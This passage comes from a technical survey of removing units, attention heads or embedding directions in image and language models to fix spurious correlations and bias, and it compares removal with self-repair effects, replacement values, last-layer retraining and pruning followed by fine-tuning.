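Attention heads are larger than neurons, and each outputs a whole list of numbers. Researchers have removed them mainly from CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions similar, as measured by

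$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\mathrm{image}}(I),M_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\mathrm{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

for an image $I$ and a text $t$. To classify a picture, one can compare it with texts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and choose the more similar one. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the task. CLIP may still associate waterbirds with water, since most photographs on the web show them there.

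Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to separate the contributions of individual heads. Each layer of CLIP's image transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum:

$$M_{\mathrm{image}}(I)=e_0+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\sum_l r_l$$

Here $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $r_l$ is the contribution of the rest of the layer, and $e_0$ is the starting value. Gandelsman and colleagues examined only the heads in the last four attention layers, because replacing the contributions of the earlier attention layers with their averages barely changed CLIP's accuracy.

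The TextSpan algorithm describes an attention head in words. It searches a large pool of descriptions for the one whose similarity to the head's output varies most from image to image. It then removes that description's direction from the output and repeats the search. For one head, the results included "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", which suggests that the head helps to count. Other heads matched descriptions of colours, shapes, letters or locations.

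When Gandelsman and colleagues removed heads associated with the background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 48% to 73%. They replaced only each head's term in the final sum. Later layers still receive the head's original output, so the replacement value can't distort their computations, but they can still use the head's information about the background.

A person has to decide which descriptions indicate a spurious cue, and that choice may affect the result. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied TextSpan to three sizes of CLIP and improved worst-group accuracy by 8 to 17 points.

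### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Yeo and colleagues proposed Locate-Then-Correct, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the heads. It uses only images in which the cue conflicts with the class, such as waterbirds on land. For each image, it finds the head that contributes most to the choice between the two classes. It then compares how often each head comes first on misclassified images with how often it does on correctly classified ones:

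$$V_S=\sigma(V_{\mathrm{wrong}}-V_{\mathrm{correct}})$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the heads whose difference exceeds a threshold. If a head comes first in 40% of the mistakes but only 10% of the correct answers, the difference is 0.3, which suggests that the head carries the cue. Reversing the subtraction identifies heads that help to recognise the class.

Using only conflicting images in the search is essential. When Yeo and colleagues used all images, the method failed to distinguish the two kinds of head in the smallest model, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%.

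The correction replaces the suspected heads' output with the average, although zero worked equally well, and strengthens the heads that recognise the class. GPT-4o first lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and CLIP's text network turns each difference into a direction. The method then strengthens the class heads by doubling the part of their output that points in these directions. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

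| CLIP model | Original | Ablation only | Strengthening only | Both | Both, with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 51.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 43.1% |

Ablation helped all three models, but strengthening useful heads helped more. In ViT-L/14, ablation added less than two points once the useful heads had been strengthened. The random control shows that choosing the right heads matters for the combined method, but it doesn't test ablation separately, because strengthening random heads may cause most of the damage.

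Yeo and colleagues found that the suspected heads seemed to link the background with the kind of bird. Ablating them reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds much less than ablating the heads that identify backgrounds. This is useful for a repair because the model may still need to recognise water for other purposes.

The evidence that Yeo and colleagues found the right heads is weaker for gender bias. They compared CLIP's accuracy on men and women in the ten occupations with the largest gaps. In ViT-B/16, ablating the selected heads reduced the average gap from 74.0 points to 43.9, and the full method reduced it to 10.0. But applying the full method to random heads reduced it to 30.5, and in all three models this narrowed the gap more than ablating the selected heads did. Sun and colleagues had similarly reduced unfairness by adjusting random neurons. A gap can also shrink because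 the model becomes less accurate for the group it used to favour, so interpreting this result requires the accuracy for each gender.

### Gender was easier to locate than age

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that cause gender and age bias. They used ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. The model labelled 13.4% of the female doctors as doctors and 78.2% as nurses. For male doctors, the figures were 37.2% and 39.4%.

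They measured bias with Cramér's V, which indicates how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender or age among people with the same true occupation:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions differ from what we would expect if they were independent of the group. $N$ is the number of images, $G$ the number of demographic groups and $K$ the number of predicted occupations. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means perfect association.

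Yasser and colleagues chose heads by comparing each head's average output for an occupation with text embeddings for that occupation and for demographic groups, such as "woman" or "older person". They selected four of the model's 384 heads for gender and three for age. As controls, they used the same number of random heads from the same layers, with ten repetitions.

| Measure | Original | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
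|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias ($V$) | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Age bias ($V$) | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 |

The average reduction in gender bias was only 5%, but it was much larger for some occupations. Among doctors, $V$ fell from 0.399 to 0.212, and most of that drop came from a single head in the last layer. The share of female doctors correctly classified as doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. The model still classified 55.3% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 36.7% of male doctors.

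The ablation that produced this improvement also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 points, although overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.30% to 64.72%. The head had apparently helped the model recognise nurses by treating women in medical settings as nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore describe ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

The selection thresholds were chosen by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one with the least bias on the same images used for the final result, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The random control doesn't fully correct for this, because nobody searched for the best of many random sets. Still, gender bias fell by 0.019, while the random results varied by only about 0.002, so the search probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

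The age results don't show that age bias is spread throughout the model. The method may have chosen the wrong heads, as Yasser and colleagues acknowledge. Guard, the occupation with the largest age bias, was also a poor test because the data contained only 29 older guards. The model recognised 13 of them both before and after ablation.

The most influential gender head was also on the list of age heads. Ablating it reduced gender bias but slightly increased age bias among guards, so even a head with a fairly clear description can affect more than one kind of prediction.

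### The clearest heads are also the most useful

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) found that removing heads with a clear meaning does the most damage. They used TextSpan to get five descriptions for each head and asked ChatGPT to name the concept the descriptions shared. Three language models then judged whether each description fitted the concept. A head received one point for every description that all three accepted, so a head with five points had the most consistent meaning.

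The experimenters disabled all the heads with five points in six CLIP models. In one version of ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Disabling heads with at most one point lowered it only to 65.4%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads also did less damage.

Madasu and colleagues then tested social bias by having the models retrieve pictures for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a biologist". They measured bias with MaxSkew, which compares each group's share of the top results with an equal share and reports the largest excess on a logarithmic scale. The table shows results for FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by race and gender.

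| CLIP model | Race bias before | Race bias after | Gender bias before | Gender bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 61.75 | 60.47 | 41.24 | 41.11 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 64.61 | 55.55 | 40.19 | 38.21 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 59.28 | 59.75 | 34.70 | 32.23 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 61.92 | 55.59 | 43.02 | 39.17 |

Bias usually fell, but often only slightly, and in one model race bias rose. On a second set of pictures, gender bias in the OpenAI version of ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03. Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads with the clearest meanings contribute to both accuracy and bias.

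The evidence for accuracy is stronger than the evidence for bias, because the bias tests have no random-head control. A model that is worse at recognising biologists will choose pictures more randomly, and random choices from a balanced collection favour no group. Some of the reduction in measured bias may therefore come from general damage to the model.

### Removing a direction instead of a head

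A direction in CLIP's final embedding can be a narrower target than a whole head. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder to find features associated with a cue, such as "male" or "female". They didn't set these features to zero. Their method, DIAL, removes the part of the embedding that points in the features' directions:

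$$e_{\mathrm{clean}}=e-\lambda QQ^{T}e$$

Here $e$ is the reconstructed embedding, $Q$ contains the directions to remove, and $\lambda$ sets how much of them to remove, from 0 to 1.

Removing a whole direction can also remove useful information if a useful feature points partly the same way. In the toy layer, setting the grass feature to zero leaves the shape pattern at (1, 1), but removing the whole grass direction reduces it to (0.4, −0.2). The classifier could still recognise cows from this weaker signal if its final weights suited the new values. The advantage of removing the direction is that it doesn't require estimating exactly how active the grass feature is.

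DIAL limits the damage by correcting only images whose classification the cue seems likely to harm. It selects them by measuring their distance from the average embedding of their predicted class and comparing them with similar images. On blond-hair recognition in celebrity photographs, it raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2% and its average accuracy from 81.2% to 86.9%.

A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need to know the cue in advance. It finds features whose removal changes a prediction, then keeps the ones that do this most often in the suspicious images. It also reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.2%. Single features can therefore change predictions in CLIP, although none of the eight Sharma tested in the aircraft classifier did.

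## What other damage does removal do, and can the network compensate?

A classifier can lose most of its ability to recognise one class while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Bau and colleagues showed this for ski resorts in a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups of units without retraining the network.

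| Units left on | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If it almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% means that the share of ski resorts it recognises fell from about 63% to about 7%.

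Overall accuracy hides this because each class contributes only 1/365 of it. A class that fell from 100% to zero would lower overall accuracy by 0.27 points. The actual drop of 0.7 points equals a total of about 256 points across all classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so removing the units must have lowered accuracy on other scenes too.

Classes other than ski resorts are also vulnerable. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the selection doesn't exaggerate the result. GAN Dissection also removed 20 of 512 units from a layer. In a classifier, a repair of that size could destroy the ability to recognize a class without a noticeable drop in overall accuracy.

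### Why researchers disagreed about selective units

Overall and per-class accuracy can even support opposite conclusions about the same kind of unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

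Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for waterfalls and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while a unit active only for waterfalls has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much each removal raised the network's overall loss on test images. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, it was close to zero. They concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying such units to understand the network may be misleading.

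Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar tests but looked at each class separately. Removing a unit for beds from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

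The two sets of results are compatible. Losing 50 points on waterfalls, one of 365 classes, lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. If removing an unselective unit lowered accuracy by one point in every class, overall accuracy would also fall by one point. That unit would seem seven times as important as the waterfall unit by overall accuracy, but only one-fiftieth as important by the damage to the worst-affected class. Among the units they tested, Zhou and colleagues found that removing less selective ones tended to lower overall accuracy more, while removing more selective ones did more damage to a single class.

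The largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if all of them are noise. Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by rotating the layer, so that each direction they removed was a random mixture of units. The largest drop for a single class was smaller for these mixtures than for real units, so selective units carry information that particular classes depend on.

Ablation can't show whether the network had to learn selective units, so in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks didn't need selective units, and some did better without them. But a repair starts with a trained network, so the damage depends on whether that network uses the unit. The units with the clearest diagnosis will often be selective, and the damage from removing them will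 be concentrated in a few classes, where an average over all classes is least likely to reveal it.

Removal can also help some classes. Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains in a few classes that had no obvious connection to the removed unit. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) report a clearer case in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, which looked for neurons in a general-purpose audio model that were active mainly for a few classes. Zeroing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop, while removing 26 random neurons had no effect. The researchers suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons. In a separate test with emotional speech, removing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness made the model worse at recognising both.

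The music collection has only 100 clips per genre, so the gain for country and pop may come from a handful of clips. But the experiment illustrates that the label on a group of neurons is an unreliable guide to which classes will change. Anyone who had tested only classical music and jazz would have missed the improvement, and could also have missed damage to other genres.

### Objects that survive the removal of their units

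In generators, the effect of removing units depends heavily on the object and the scene. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 units at a time from their conference-room generator, most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs usually only became smaller and sparser.

The experimenters suspect that this reflects which objects the generator has learned are optional in a scene. A conference room can be empty of people but hardly of chairs. The same reasoning could explain why windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms, since nearly all photographed bedrooms have windows.

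A simpler possibility is that more units draw chairs than draw curtains. In one living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in a layer matched sofas, so removing 20 of them would leave most of the sofa units on. Removing equal shares of the relevant units, instead of 20 every time, would help distinguish these explanations. If chairs still appeared with 90% of their units off, the number of units couldn't fully explain why chairs survive.

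If many units draw an artifact such as a smear, removing the diagnosed ones may shrink it, which can look like a partial success. Something else may also take its place. In some scenes, the generator drew paintings where the windows had been. Counting only windows would make the removal look complete, although the wall still has a framed rectangle on it. Counting only smears could similarly miss a new defect of another kind.

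Later layers can also cancel a change made in an earlier one. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at single positions in a church generator. This often produced a door when the position was on a building, with a size and style that suited the wall. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

To find out where the signal went, Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed relative to its usual activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger where the door would have been near a building than where it would have been near trees or sky. So the later layers respond to the same input differently depending on the surroundings, although the researchers leave open how these layers suppress the door.

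Failing to insert an object at one position therefore doesn't prove that the units never cause it. The same would apply to switching on artifact units in an image of a clean bedroom, the causal test missing from GAN Dissection. Units that produced no smear on the bed might still produce one on the wall.

### Self-repair in language models

Research on language models has examined more closely how a network's output can survive the loss of an important part. As in CLIP, each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next word. One can therefore calculate how much a layer adds directly to a word's logit, then remove the layer and see how far the logit actually falls. Researchers call the shortfall self-repair:

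$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, because changes elsewhere in the model make up for that much of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether a language model with seven billion parameters compensates for removal, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output for an unrelated prompt. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from later layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word and now lowered it less.

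The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so trains the network to work with parts missing. Dropout therefore can't explain every case of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that recovery after removing a single attention head was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. Part of the recovery came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the other contributions are larger after the division. They roughly estimate that this step can make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

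They also traced some of the recovery to a small number of neurons that oppose the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although no other part has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true and varied the main neuron's signal gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution $E_r$ of a later part $r$ followed a straight line:

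$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part works against the neuron, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after the loss would instead give a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of the 81 testable parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well.

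The 81 parts were all linked to words for true or false, so the proportion that opposes the signal may be different elsewhere. But opposition seems to be common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added when the model processes ordinary text.

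Whichever explanation is right, testing components one at a time can miss those that keep a behaviour going after others are removed. In the small language model GPT-2, researchers had already identified eight backup attention heads, which help complete a sentence with the right name when the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the effect of removing each one. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the three main heads already off, the figure rose to 94%. This suggests repeating the diagnosis after the first removal in a repair, because the units that now sustain the failure may have looked irrelevant before.

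### Do image models compensate too?

The closest test in image models removed whole blocks instead of units. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) examined classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image as a sequence. In the smallest of the three models, removing one block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. But across the models, removing all blocks of one type did up to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

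Removing a group of blocks might do extra damage only because it disturbs the network more. To test this, Kousar and Zia applied disturbances of the same size but with their channels shuffled. The damage from these compounded far less, so the blocks of each type evidently carry information that the others can partly replace. For two neighbouring blocks, however, disturbances that kept the alignment between the blocks' changes reproduced most of the extra damage.

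This experiment shows that image classifiers can tolerate individual losses that would be harmful in combination. It doesn't show that a later block changes its behaviour when an earlier one is missing, as McGrath and colleagues observed in a language model. Two blocks that always do the same job would give a similar result even if neither changed when the other was removed.

The two kinds of model may also differ. Patrawala and colleagues cite a study of vision transformers in which layers tended to reinforce each other's output, whereas neighbouring layers in most language models partly cancelled each other out. This finding is an average over whole layers, so individual units could still oppose each other.

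Zhou and colleagues saw a different kind of compensation develop during training. When they trained a scene classifier with dropout in its last convolutional layer, information about each class spread over many units there, and removing any one of them did little damage. Single units in the preceding layer became more important. The same class can therefore depend on one unit in one network and on many in another, so copying a repair between networks is risky.

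The nearest evidence on self-repair in generators comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who could still recover memorised images after five rounds of pruning a diffusion model. But they found these images by searching for new inputs. Self-repair would mean that the original prompt produced the copies again because other parts of the network had made up for the missing neurons.

### Damage from the replacement value

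The replacement value can do damage, known as spoofing, on top of the damage from deleting the unit's information. Li and Janson found a way to put a limit on the damage from deletion.

Let $g(a)$ be the model's average loss when a component always outputs the constant $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant with the lowest loss. If the replacement $A$ comes from some other source that has nothing to do with the current input, then

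$$g(a^*)\le\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$$

because an average of losses can't be lower than the lowest one. Zero, the mean and a value taken from another random input all meet this condition, and all of them remove everything the component had measured about the current input. If one of them does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from the replacement value.

The extra damage was large. Li and Janson removed attention heads and larger blocks from GPT-2 and tested how well it completed a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its mean, and 17.7% as much as using its value from another input. Zero ablation therefore made the typical component seem about nine times as important as it was.

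Setting units to zero can do less damage than replacing them with their mean, as it did in Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers. The activation function in those networks turns every negative value into zero, so a unit outputs zero when it detects nothing. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth. Its mean is 1, a value it never outputs, while its usual output is 0. This may be why using the mean did more damage.

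The scale from Ahmad and colleagues' experiment helps to show when zero is a bad choice. If $m$ is the midpoint between a unit's outputs for two opposite cases and $h$ is half the distance between them, then a replacement value $v$ sits at

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{h}$$

Suppose a unit outputs 6 for grass and 2 for bare ground. The midpoint is 4 and half the distance is 2, so on a scale where grass is 1 and bare ground is −1, an output of zero sits at (0 − 4)/2, or −2. Setting the unit to zero therefore gives the later layers a stronger signal against grass than bare ground does. Setting it to 4 instead would make the classifier neutral about grass.

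An unsuitable replacement value can also create an apparent improvement. Rushing and Nanda found a head for which zero ablation could raise the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. Only the normalisation step came after this head, so no other part could have compensated. For this reason, they advise against zero ablation in language models. Progressive GANs also normalise their activity in each layer, so zeroing units could have a similar side effect there. The random-unit control in GAN Dissection makes this unlikely to explain the whole repair, though the random units may have been less active than the flagged ones.

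Kousar and Zia use shuffled disturbances as a stricter control. They calculate how mean ablation would change a block's output, then apply a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but with its values shuffled across channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, this did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablation. The single-block results are therefore weak evidence of what each block computes. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the test can detect meaningful content where it exists.

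One could test a repair the same way. If a shuffled change removed smears just as well, the generator would be responding to any disturbance of that size in that layer, and diagnosing particular units would have contributed nothing.

### Which measurements would reveal the damage?

Assessing the damage to a classifier requires the accuracy of every class before and after the removal. When there are many classes, the largest loss can overstate the damage. Suppose each class has 100 test images, and an ablation changes whether the answer is correct on ten of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The typical change per class is then about three points, but the worst of 365 classes would appear to lose about nine by chance. Finding the damaged classes with one set of images and measuring their losses on another avoids this problem.

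Measuring the damage to a generator requires a sample of images that wasn't selected for defects. Out of 2,000 random bedrooms, perhaps 100 have a smear. Generating all 2,000 again from the same random numbers, with the units off, would show how many smears disappear and how many clean pictures get worse. If removal spoiled just 2% of the 1,900 clean pictures, it would create 38 new failures, which is substantial damage even if all 100 smears disappeared. Counting common objects in both versions would also show whether lamps or windows had vanished along with the smears.

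Trying several replacement values for a unit helps show why removing it reduces a failure. If the failure becomes rarer with each of zero, the mean and a constant fitted on separate images, the likely reason is that the network has lost the unit's information. If it becomes rarer only with zero, that value may itself be pushing the output in a helpful direction. This can still be useful, but simply changing the classifier's decision threshold might do the same.

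The last check is to use images from a different source. Kousar and Zia repeated their experiments at a higher resolution and on corrupted images, and they recalculated the average outputs for the new resolution. Recalculating makes sense for measuring what a block contributes. A repair, however, has to use the value its developers chose in advance. If that value is the average over sunny photographs, it may be far from normal for night photographs, so the test should keep the value fixed.

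## When does changing the weights or retraining work better than removing units?

Removing a unit deletes everything it contributes, useful or not. Other repairs keep the unit and change how the network uses its output, or change that output only in some images. These repairs usually need labelled images, a detector for the cue, or something else that removal doesn't, so they are worthwhile only if they repair more or damage less.

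### Refitting the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the usual way, then replace only the last layer's weights with new ones fitted on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. To balance the dataset, they keep all images from the smallest of these groups and draw the same number from each of the others.

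The network still contains the cue, but relying on it no longer reduces the error on the balanced images. In the earlier toy layer, refitting could produce 2 × A − B, which cancels the grass.

This works only if the network has learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by showing a network trained on the usual Waterbirds images the same birds on a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the normal test images. Both networks had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

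| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually predicts the correct label. A classifier that stops using the cue therefore loses average accuracy, about four or five points here.

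The method needs cue labels only for the images used in refitting. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network and uses a cue label for every training image. It did about equally well, with worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on blond hair. Refitting with 1.2 million images took minutes on one graphics processor once the features had been computed.

But refitting the last layer can't supply features that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet classifier on pictures without their natural texture, to make it rely more on shape. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

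### Is refitting a kind of pruning?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that 65% of the new weights were zero for Waterbirds and 96% for the skin images with coloured patches. Refitting had disconnected most of the neurons, much as pruning would.

Kirichenko and colleagues have few balanced images relative to the number of features, so they penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. For the skin data, they had at most 240 balanced images, 60 per group, for a ResNet50 with 2,048 features. A zero weight may therefore mean only that a neuron was redundant.

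Some of the disconnected neurons responded to the patch, not the tumour. But refitting kept some mixed neurons, which responded to the tumour in images without a patch and to the patch instead when there was one. Le and colleagues show this with example heatmaps but don't count the mixed neurons.

| Group of skin images | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
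| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The classifier now misses far fewer cancers, but it raises a false alarm for 22% of benign tumours without a patch, up from 6%.

After refitting, the classifier did better on images with a patch than on images without one, in both classes. This is odd, because patches would make no difference if the classifier ignored them, and malignant tumours with a patch would do worse if it still treated patches as a sign of a benign tumour. The explanation may be that Le and colleagues had pasted in all the patches on malignant tumours, both for refitting and for testing, so pasted patches appeared only on malignant tumours and natural ones only on benign tumours. If the network can tell the two kinds of patch apart, refitting may have taught it to rely on that difference, which is also a spurious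 cue.

### Several repairs of the same network

Le and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their later study, where they applied several repairs to a ResNet18 trained on the skin images. The table also gives the average spurious score of the neurons still connected to the output.

| Repair | Worst-group accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Disconnect the clearest patch neurons | 40% | – |
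| Fine-tune the last layer on balanced images | 51% | – |
| Disconnect patch neurons, then fine-tune the last layer | 56% | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining | 71% | 0.39 |
| Learned pruning of the whole network | 73% | 0.18 |

Disconnecting the patch neurons and then fine-tuning gained 19 points, while fine-tuning alone gained 14. The refitting method mattered more than the pruning. Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure did 20 points better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer, but it lowered average accuracy from 85% to 79%. The procedure uses group accuracy on separate balanced data to choose the strength of its penalty.

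Last-layer retraining set 80% of the weights to zero but left the spurious score almost unchanged, so it didn't single out patch neurons. PruSC, a pruning method that keeps the trained weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off, did reduce the network's focus on the patch. It reached the highest worst-group accuracy, but it removed 48% of the network rather than a few diagnosed units.

Retraining also works where there are no clear units to remove. In a vision transformer without distinct patch neurons, it raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%. But it needs enough labels. With 25 labels per group, Ahsan and colleagues' feature muting did much better than retraining in one of their two networks. The pasted patches may be a problem for all the skin results, but retraining also raised the ResNet18's worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82% on Waterbirds, which has no such patches.

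### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, combine pruning with fine-tuning to repair a classifier trained on poor data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding noise to half of the 50,000 training images. Their method measures how strongly each neuron in one layer influences the output for each image, and sorts the images by these measurements into two clusters, presumed clean and presumed noisy. A linear regression predicts an image's cluster from the neurons' activity. The method disconnects the 15% of neurons with the largest coefficients and fine-tunes the network on the presumed clean images.

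| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on all images | 69.4% |
| New network trained only on the presumed clean images | 73.0% |
| Original network after pruning | 24.2% |
| Pruned, then one layer fine-tuned | 75.1% |
| Pruned, then the whole network fine-tuned | 80.2% |

Pruning alone lowered performance by 45 points and fine-tuning then raised it by 56, so the whole improvement appeared during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues interpret the large initial drop as a sign that they had precisely targeted the neurons most affected by noise. But removing neurons that the network needs for every image would also cause a large drop. The score also ignores the sign of the coefficient, so it can select neurons that are especially active on clean images.

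With all 50,000 training images, the choice of neurons to prune made little difference after fine-tuning. With four other ways of ranking the neurons, accuracy was between 41% and 55% after pruning, and between 78.5% and 79.9% after fine-tuning the whole network. With a quarter of the images, two of these rankings finished slightly ahead of Jin and colleagues' ranking. With half of the images, two of the four ended at only 12.9% and 27.4%, compared with 72.5% for Jin and colleagues' ranking. The network that ended at 12.9% was at 54.9% right after pruning, so its accuracy fell during fine-tuning.

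Pruning may still help by forcing the network to relearn part of what it knew. Testing this would require fine-tuning the intact network on the same images for the same time, and Jin and colleagues report no such control. The newly trained network can't serve as that control because it had 60 passes through the selected images, while the pruned network had 60 passes through all the images and then another 30 of fine-tuning.

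### Rewriting how one layer treats a concept

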